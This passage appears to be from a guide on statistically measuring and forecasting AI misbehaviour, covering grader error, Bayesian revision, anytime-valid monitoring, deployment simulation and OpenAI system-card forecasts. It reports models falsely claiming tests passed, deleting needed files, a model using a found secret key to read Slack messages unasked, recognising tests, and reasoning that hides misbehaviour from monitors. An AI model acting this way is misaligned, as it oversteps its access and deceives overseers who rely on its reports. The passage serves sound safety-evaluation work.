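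The correction works badly for rare behaviour, because a tiny error in the specificity can change the answer completely:

| Specificity the team assumes | False positives per 100,000 | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 22.5 |
| 99.995% | 5 | 16.3 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 10 |
| 99.98% | 20 | −2.5 |

The last result is impossible. An error in the sensitivity changes the result much less. If the team assumed 70% instead of 80%, it would get 11.4.

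To find out which specificity is right, people have to label honest sessions and count how many the grader flags. If they label 10,000 and the grader flags none, the false positive rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000 by the rule of three, which is three times the rate of misbehaviour the team is trying to measure. To estimate a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20%, they would need about 96 false positives, which would take nearly a million labelled sessions.

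Social media companies have the same difficulty with posts that break their rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs every day. If 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong, so Pinterest chooses the grader's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. Because grader errors tend to raise the measured rate of rare behaviour, Pinterest also treats a sudden rise as suspect until it has graded the same items again and human experts have checked the most influential ones. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and Marlin's false positive rate is more than half of its measured rate.

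It is easier for Marlin's team to reread all 18 flagged sessions, which removes the false positives whatever the specificity is. The team then divides the 8 confirmed cases by the 80% sensitivity and gets back to 10.

Rereading flagged sessions doesn't reveal the failures that the grader missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models grading customer transaction agents, the grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If Marlin's grader caught exactly 20% of false reports and flagged none in 100,000 sessions, the upper bound on the rate of false reports would be 15 per 100,000 instead of 3. The team can make that adjustment only if it knows the grader's sensitivity, the share of false reports it catches. Otherwise, as *Catching One in Five* argues, a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate until people have checked a sample themselves. *Bias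 and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a developer can reuse an old sensitivity estimate for a different model only by assuming that the grader makes the same errors on both models.

A random sample of unflagged sessions would contain hardly any failures, so the checkers would spend most of their time on honest sessions. Dobi and colleagues get more information from the same number of labels by sampling riskier items more often and giving each one less weight. Marlin's team could read sessions with failed commands at fifty times the usual rate and count each as one-fiftieth of a session. The estimate would still be right on average, and the team would find more real cases. The team would also have to keep reading some sessions that look safe, and a single failure there could make the estimate jump because it would carry fifty times the weight of one in a session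 with failed commands.

### Revising a forecast after a surprise

The rule of three does not account for what the team believed before the test. Bayesian revision combines those beliefs, expressed as a prior distribution over possible failure rates, with the data to get a posterior distribution. A common choice for counts of rare events is a Poisson distribution, which applies when the events happen independently at a constant rate, with a Gamma prior for that rate. Littlewood and Strigini also used a Gamma prior, which is convenient because the revision then requires only addition.

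Suppose the team expects a behaviour in 2 of every 100,000 turns, and gives this forecast as much weight as it would give to 100,000 turns of data. The prior is then equivalent to having already seen 2 events in 100,000 turns. After release, the team finds 35 events in another 100,000 turns. The posterior mean is:

(2 + 35) / (100,000 + 100,000) = 18.5 per 100,000

The posterior mean depends heavily on the weight given to the forecast. If the team had given its forecast the weight of a million turns, the prior would count as 20 events in those turns, and the posterior mean would be only 5 per 100,000. A team can therefore protect a bad forecast by claiming to have been very sure of it, which is one reason to write down the weight before release.

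The figure of 18.5 follows correctly from the assumptions, but the team shouldn't trust it. Under the original prior, the chance of 35 or more events was about one in two billion. The revised estimate doesn't fit the observed count either. If the true rate were 18.5 per 100,000, the chance of 35 or more events would be about one in 2,500. The formula has averaged two pieces of evidence that contradict each other, and the more likely explanation is that something was wrong with how the team made the forecast.

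The team can include this possibility in the calculation. Suppose it had allowed a 1% chance that its forecasting method was broken, in which case any rate from 0 to 100 per 100,000 was equally likely. The chance of seeing exactly 35 events would be about 1% if the method was broken and about one in four billion if it worked. After seeing the 35 events, the team should be almost certain that the method was broken, with odds of several hundred thousand to one. Its estimate of the rate then moves to about 36 per 100,000, because it no longer has reason to average in the original forecast.

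Statisticians call this kind of comparison "model checking". The team asks what data its assumptions would usually produce, and if the real data look very different, it examines the assumptions before using them to revise anything. One of Williams and colleagues' forecasts was off by a similar factor, and they blamed mainly the simulation that had produced it. For Marlin, the team might first count how many customers the 35 events came from. If 30 came from one customer's script, they were not independent, and the rate for everyone else may be close to the forecast. The team should test any explanation it settles on against turns that nobody has examined yet, because it chose the explanation to fit the 35 events.

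### Scoring probability forecasts

Because a single outcome may be luck, a scoring rule is most useful when the team averages its results over many claims.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. If the team gives a claim an 80% probability, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim proves true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it proves false.

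The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. For the same 80% forecast, it is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the claim proves true and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it proves false.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. If 80% of claims like this one are true, a forecaster who states 80% gets an average Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who exaggerates to 100% is wrong a fifth of the time and averages 0.20, which is worse, and so does one who cautiously states 60%.

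The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives a claim 99.9% and it proves false, the Brier score is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1. The logarithmic score, which has no maximum, is 6.9. It becomes infinite if a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, and no later success can make up for that. Williams and colleagues use a logarithmic score and avoid forecasting exactly zero by adding half an event to every count before turning it into a forecast.

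For rare misbehaviour, the logarithmic score is much more useful than the Brier score. In the earlier example of 35 events in 100,000 turns, a forecaster who predicted 2 per 100,000 would have a total Brier score of 34.999, and one who predicted 35 would have 34.988. Their total logarithmic scores would be about 381 and 314. The Brier score hardly changes because both forecasters gave a probability close to zero on every turn, and squaring the small difference between those probabilities makes it even smaller. A company that used the Brier score to rate such forecasts could conclude that an error by a factor of 17 hardly mattered.

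### Looking at the data more than once

Marlin's assumption log specifies a sample of 200,000 sessions and a threshold of 55 flags. Those figures are based on the team counting flags once, at the end, but a team with a live dashboard will probably check every morning.

Suppose the team runs a new test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over ten weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Over a year it is 93%. If the team instead retests the whole accumulated record each week, the chance rises more slowly, because each week's record includes all the earlier ones. But it still keeps rising, and a team that kept testing forever would be certain to get a false alarm. A manager who checks every day and ends the test on the first day the numbers look good can also get false reassurance.

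In an anytime-valid test, the chance of a false alarm stays within a fixed limit however often the team checks the results and whenever it stops. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires that, if the assumed model is correct, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most α, a limit the team chooses, such as 5%.

One way to build such a test is to imagine a sceptic who bets against the team's claim. The claim is that the grader flags no more than 2 in 10,000 sessions, and the sceptic suspects 6 in 10,000. She starts with $1. Each flagged session triples her money, because a flag is three times as likely at her rate as at the team's. Each unflagged session multiplies it by 0.9996, because that result is slightly less likely at her rate. If the flag rate is exactly 2 in 10,000, the bet is fair:

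0.0002 × 3 + 0.9998 × 0.9996 = 1

On average, she neither gains nor loses. By Ville's inequality, if the bets are fair or worse, the chance that her money ever grows from $1 to $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check her balance after every session and raise an alarm if it reaches $20, while keeping the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. For a different limit α on that chance, the team raises the alarm at 1/α dollars.

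After 10,000 sessions, she has about 16 cents if there were 2 flags and about $40 if there were 7, in which case the alarm has already sounded. If the true rate is 6 in 10,000, the alarm sounds after somewhat more than 10,000 sessions on average, so the team doesn't have to wait for all 200,000.

However, she may miss a smaller problem. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, the claim is false, but her money tends to shrink and will probably never reach $20. With the single count of 200,000 sessions, she would detect that problem about seven times in ten. She could do better by splitting her dollar between several suspected rates, but she would then take longer to detect each one.

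Developers can use the same method to monitor a single piece of work. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a second program to score a model's work after each step. The monitor calculates how many times more likely those scores are in work that fails than in work that succeeds, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that nobody had yet used such tests to check whether an organisation still has enough evidence to govern a system.

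With enough data, any of these tests will detect differences too small to matter. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals decide in advance how large a drop in performance they will tolerate, and then test whether the real drop is larger. The paper covers models that make medical predictions and excludes language models, but a developer can apply the same idea to language models too. Marlin's claim already includes such a tolerance.

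An anytime-valid test protects the team only against bad luck. If an engineer rewrites the grader's instructions in the third week and the grader starts flagging honest sessions, the sceptic's money will grow even though Marlin hasn't changed. If the company replaces Marlin's weights, the team has to start the bet again at $1.

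## Forecasts of model misbehaviour checked against production data

The claim in Marlin's log, that Marlin misreports tests in no more than 2 of every 10,000 sessions, requires an estimate of how often this happens in real use. Williams and colleagues estimate such frequencies through deployment simulation, which means replaying past real conversations with an unreleased model. Difficult test prompts can't provide this estimate. If testers write 500 prompts designed to make Marlin misreport its tests, and it does so in response to 40 of them, the team has found a weakness but doesn't know how often customers will encounter it.

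### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a customer spent an afternoon in March asking the old version of Marlin to repair a payment page. After several exchanges, she wrote, "Do all the tests pass now?" To find out what the new version would have replied, the team can give it the same conversation up to that question. Williams and colleagues turn this idea into a forecast in five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each message and everything before it, and discard everything after it.
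2. The new model writes the next reply to each message, in software that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. They add any important new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count how often the grader flags it. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, they run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the rates.

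Because the sample is random, common requests appear often and odd ones rarely, as in real use, and nobody has to guess which requests will cause trouble. But the new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation leaves out how users would have responded to that reply. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

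### The test on GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four OpenAI models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues committed to forecasts before seeing the outcomes only for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, and most of the others cover dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

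The researchers filed three hypotheses and a scoring method with a public registry so that they couldn't choose a flattering test later. The first hypothesis was that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour more accurately than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The second was that simulation would also beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that earlier models had handled badly. The third was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

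Simulation beat the difficult prompts, but it did not beat "no change" overall. Williams and colleagues report how the result developed as they revised the forecasts and corrected mistakes:

| Version of the forecasts | Simulation against "no change" | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
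| Revised by 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.0469) |

The p-value is the probability of an average result at least this favourable to simulation if neither method were really better. Only nine categories have difficult prompts, so if chance decided which method did better in each, there would be 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. In 24 of these, simulation would do at least as well as it actually did, so the p-value is 24/512 = 0.0469.

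After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the team made the simulation more realistic and replaced its original forecasts. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes, so they didn't fit the new forecasts to them. But when OpenAI decided to release the model, it had only the original forecasts, shown in the first row, which weren't significantly more accurate than either rival's.

The corrections in the last row fixed two mistakes that had both favoured simulation. One was in the calculation for the difficult prompts, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Because the team made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final 0.0469 as confirming their hypothesis.

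The difficult prompts may also have been a weak baseline for judging simulation. To convert test results into rates, the team fitted a line for each category relating how often a model failed the prompts to how often it misbehaved in real use. Each line was based on only three earlier models, which is very few. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and simulation had forecast 12.0. Nearly all of simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts came from non-violent crime, sexual content and extremism.

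"No change" was a stronger baseline because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. A few common behaviours also had a large effect on the average because the team used a logarithmic score. For fabricated facts, simulation forecast 127 per 100,000 replies and "no change" predicted 268, while the graders found 322. Without that category, simulation would have had the better average score. That lead would have depended on its accurate forecast for lying about tools, where it predicted 198, "no change" predicted 65, and the graders found 207. One release with 20 categories is too little evidence to show which method is generally better.

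### Large changes and small ones

Williams and colleagues report that simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of the same 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. All 13 cases concern forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Four are forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the team reconstructed the other nine afterwards.

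Three of the difficult prompts' six misses occurred because no model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test results couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten and the difficult prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Simulation's lead is much smaller in both comparisons than in the headline result.

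Concentrating on large changes is reasonable because they are the most likely to affect a release decision, but nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Selecting those cases afterwards also removes the ones where a "no change" forecast does best. For GPT-5.4, simulation came closer to the observed rate than "no change" did in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the 9 others.

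The study's correlation between forecast and observed rates should also be compared with that of a "no change" forecast. Over 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but most of this comes from differences between categories. Concealing uncertainty is about fifty times as common as extremism, and any forecast that gets this roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for "no change".

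The typical size of the errors is more useful to a developer. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with this error would be 15 or about 7. That is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but not to check a claim like Marlin's, which would be true at 2 in 10,000 replies and false at 3.

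### The forecast that missed by a factor of 21

GPT-5.1 began doing what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which means using its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have revealed this before release, even though the older conversations they replayed contained no examples of it. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases.

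An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new misbehaviour, as predicted. This supports the prediction only if the audit would have caught new misbehaviour. Catching calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 is some evidence that the audit works, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Simulation did much worse at forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the graders found 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast was for a large fall, but the rate tripled. A developer who relied on the forecast might have stopped working on the problem.

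To locate the cause of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This gives a third rate, which separates the total error into two parts:

observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / replay rate) × (replay rate / forecast)

The observed rate and the replay rate come from the same model and the same conversations, so a gap between them means the simulated software differs from the real product. The replay rate and the forecast use the same model in the same simulated software, but the forecast uses conversations from the time of GPT-5.2, so a gap between them means people's conversations with the model have changed.

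For example, if the forecast is 10, the replay rate 30 and the observed rate 60, changed traffic accounts for a factor of 3 and unrealistic software for a factor of 2. The errors can also cancel. If the forecast and the observed rate are both 10 but the replay rate is 20, the forecast looks perfect even though each part is off by a factor of 2, and the errors may not cancel in the next forecast.

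For GPT-5.4, unrealistic software caused most of the largest errors. With perfectly realistic software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since corrected this. The finding is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't stop users from changing what they ask.

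Still, users had little reason to change their behaviour much between these releases, which were only months apart and all offered through the same chat product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. If the new Marlin could run a project unattended for a week, customers would give it work that the old conversations don't contain.

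Rates also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more from week to week than between models, although the largest changes were between models. OpenAI was also updating its standing instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, but now think the most recent ones would probably have been better.

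### Whether models recognise the simulation

A forecast would also be too low if the model recognised the simulation and behaved better because of it. Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each conversation came from a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the model's work.

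| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The tests were easy to recognise by their format, which included exam-style questions and requests to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When the judge mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

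These results are good evidence that replayed chats don't look like tests to GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the results don't cover the most important case for a forecast, where a new model continues an older model's conversations. The new model might notice that it would never have written the earlier replies. The method also can't detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

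### Simulating the tools

Chat replies are relatively easy to replay, but Marlin also edits files and runs commands, which are harder to replay. Suppose that in March the old Marlin searched a customer's server for unused files. By the time the team replays that session in June, the server has changed. The team also can't give the unreleased model access to the real server, because it might delete something, and the simulation is meant to discover such behaviour before it does harm.

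Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. When the new model runs a command, the simulator writes what the command would have returned. They tested the approach on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of past commands and their results. It also had read-only access to network services.

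To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The simulated ending passed as real 11.6% of the time with none of the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% is chance. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in the real sessions.

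This average could hide a problem with the sessions a developer most needs to see. The simulator can copy the recorded results when the new model runs the same commands as the old one, but it has to invent more when the new model does something different, such as searching for passwords. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful when the new model departs substantially from it.

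### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has started publishing these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. It called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases.

The estimate covered the model without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower. Checking such a forecast also requires counting what the safeguards blocked, as with Marlin's password filter.

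Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the harassment rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship model, at 8.6 per 100,000. Most of the fall from 56 must have come from changes in how OpenAI simulated and measured the behaviour, because when OpenAI ran both models through its newer simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment.

OpenAI said that the same changes prevented it from fairly comparing its GPT-5.5 forecasts with production data, and that it would make such checks a priority for future cards. Replacing a flawed simulation is reasonable, as the calculator hacking forecast shows, but OpenAI could have kept the old graders and run them once more on the new conversations, as the fifth step of its own method requires. A developer that changes its measurements with every release needs to rerun the old ones to find out how accurate its forecasts were.

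Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself to measure the error from unrealistic software. This should make the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol more reliable. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour. Several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI also compared the two models' simulated rates with each other. If the simulation misses half of each model's violations, the ratio between their rates is still correct. This requires the simulation to distort both rates by the same proportion, which could easily fail to hold if one model uses its browser in a new way.

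The comparison suggested that forbidden sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. OpenAI expected the overall amount of forbidden content to stay about the same. Its test for a real difference allows up to a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, and it did not correct for testing many categories, so one or two of the reported changes might be due to chance. OpenAI also found no calculator hacking in the simulation, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version of the simulation missed most of it.

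OpenAI made a separate forecast for its own staff's coding sessions. Simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that a reasonable user wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When staff began using the model, OpenAI found increases "of similar magnitude" through monitoring. This check was much looser than the scored comparison for GPT-5.4.

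### GPT-6 Astra and the return of evaluation awareness

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) continues the forecasts for staff coding sessions. Its sections on model safety and alignment, where the previous card had placed the ChatGPT forecasts, contain no comparison of those forecasts with outcomes and no new forecasts for ChatGPT. OpenAI forecast ChatGPT misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but these reports contain a full comparison with outcomes only for GPT-5.4.

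For Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same tasks, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Astra also searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although most other kinds of flag were rarer for Astra.

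But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The remaining tasks could still include some where a model suspected a test and behaved carefully without writing down its suspicion.

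OpenAI considers the judge's ability to spot simulated sessions a better measure here, because a mixture of models had produced the original ones. By that measure, simulated sessions passed as real 42.6% of the time for Astra, 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.5% for GPT-5.5. The simulation may have become less convincing, or OpenAI's newer judge may be better at spotting it. OpenAI also reports that metagaming was almost equally common in real and simulated use, which suggests the simulation is realistic. The measures disagree, and none of them shows directly whether Astra would have behaved worse if it had believed the task was real.

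OpenAI's monitor flags misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Some of the drop from 73 to 34 could therefore be because the monitor misses more misbehaviour. Astra also did better on tests that measure a model's actions rather than its reasoning. For example, it tried to get around a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

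Replaying real work gave Astra some reason to suspect a test, but ordinary tests gave it far more. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Partly because of this awareness, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

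### What outsiders can forecast

ChatGPT conversations are private, so an outside auditor can't replay them. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the resulting rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

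The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a category, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old, but an auditor choosing between two models could still easily pick the worse one.

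Forecasts are much weaker for some kinds of misbehaviour than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar test at OpenAI with five models. They singled out six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was complete. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so models had little opportunity to misreport a long piece of work.

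Auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it became about three times as large. A grader that sees only a confident answer can't easily tell that the model is hiding its doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging which replies were misaligned. Eleven of these models were also ranked using Petri, a tool that Anthropic developed to test models in invented, high-stakes situations. Of the 55 possible pairs of those 11 models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings.

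This could mean that ordinary chats reveal how models would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more mundane explanation, that both methods mostly measure common faults such as making things up. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Changing the judge to o3 hardly affected the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

Nobody has checked the ranking against actual use either, because OpenAI doesn't have the other companies' production data. An outsider can replay WildChat and publish predicted rates, but only the developer can count what happens in private conversations. An outside auditor could file its forecasts and its grader's instructions before release, and the developer could then run that grader on production data and publish the counts. The auditor would notice if the developer changed the measurement.

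### Failures too rare to simulate

A simulation can find only behaviour that is common enough to appear in it. OpenAI says its experiments can't detect behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rarer failures before seeing one. For each query in a test set, they estimate the probability that the model would misbehave in response, which they call the elicitation probability. It can be far too small for the misbehaviour to show up if the developer asks the query only a few times. For a particular harmful output, researchers can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that output.

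Most queries have a negligible elicitation probability, but a few have a much higher one. The more queries a developer tries, the higher the largest probability is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this maximum grows in a regular way. If pₙ is the largest elicitation probability among n queries, then approximately:

−ln pₙ = c × n^(−k)

The developer estimates the constants c and k from the most dangerous queries in a small sample, then calculates pₙ for a larger n. Suppose −ln pₙ is 16 for 100 of Marlin's queries and 12 for 1,000, so that it falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase:

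| Number of queries | −ln pₙ | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

The team might see no failure in its first 1,000 queries and still have good reason to expect that a million customers' queries would include at least one that fairly often makes Marlin misbehave.

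Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. They report that their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They checked the forecasts against larger sets of test queries, whereas Williams and colleagues checked theirs against real use. The results from Jones and colleagues therefore support extrapolating to larger numbers of queries, but don't show that the test queries resembled what customers ask.

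The extrapolation assumes that the pattern continues beyond the sample. It could fail if one unusual type of request, absent from the first 1,000 queries, is far more dangerous than the rest. It also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who learns from each refusal doesn't choose requests at random, so they may find the worst query much sooner than the formula predicts.

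The two methods could complement each other, since real conversations would provide realistic queries and extrapolation would estimate the frequency of failures too rare to count. Williams and colleagues suggest a related improvement, replaying risky conversations more often and correcting the estimate for this, as Pinterest does when it measures forbidden posts. They add that even this may not be enough when a new ability creates a new danger. If the next version of Marlin can transfer money, and no customer has ever asked the old one to, the old conversations provide almost no information about how often the new version will send money to the wrong account.

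## Monitoring of systems in use

Monitoring means collecting measurements of a system while people use it. For example, if the next version of Marlin can transfer money, the company will have to learn from real transfers how often Marlin pays the wrong account. Monitoring can reveal problems that no test or replayed conversation contained, but only if those problems leave evidence and somebody examines it.

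### What a company can measure

The most direct measurements are of Marlin's outputs, such as the share of sessions in which it falsely reports that tests passed. The company can also measure what users do, such as how long they take to approve a command. It can log each time a safeguard triggers, and so count the commands its filter blocks each day. Downstream harm is usually the hardest to measure because it may happen on somebody else's computer weeks later, for example when a change Marlin made takes a customer's shop offline.

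Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The examples here are for Marlin:

| Category | What the company wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How often Marlin's edits pass the customer's tests |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How often Marlin's servers fail to answer |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its work good? | How often users undo an edit within a day |
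| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | How many planted requests for malicious software succeed |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Whether the company deletes personal data on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether new programmers who use Marlin still learn to find errors themselves |

Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025 to draw up these categories and a list of obstacles to monitoring. The first two had 33 participants from federal agencies and 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 from a wider consortium. The team also collected 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. This method shows which difficulties practitioners talk about, but not how common each difficulty is or how much harm it causes. Human factors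 came up proportionately more in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

Many of the obstacles arise because one organisation has information that another needs. If a company builds a product on another developer's model, that developer may not know how people use the product. Employees use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Participants also said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and much of the relevant information is proprietary.

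Sharing everything would still leave difficult problems. There are few agreed standards for what to measure, and often no set of correct answers to compare outputs with. Some participants didn't know what their organisation planned to do if monitoring found an anomaly. Others expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys, so the answers would come mainly from unhappy people. Participants also worried about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. Marlin's team could easily end up checking response times every day because the servers already record them, without ever asking customers whether they lost files.

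### From an event to a record

A harmful event appears in a monitoring report only after the system logs it, a grader flags it, a person reviews the flag, and somebody links it to harm. Some events drop out at each step, and if the share that drops out grows, the number of reported events can stay flat even as harm rises.

Suppose Marlin sometimes deletes files that customers need. Between January and June, these deletions double from 200 to 400 a month, while the total number of sessions stays the same:

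| Step | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Marlin deletes a needed file | 200 | 400 |
| The company's logs record it | 180 (90%) | 300 (75%) |
| The grader flags it | 90 (50%) | 120 (40%) |
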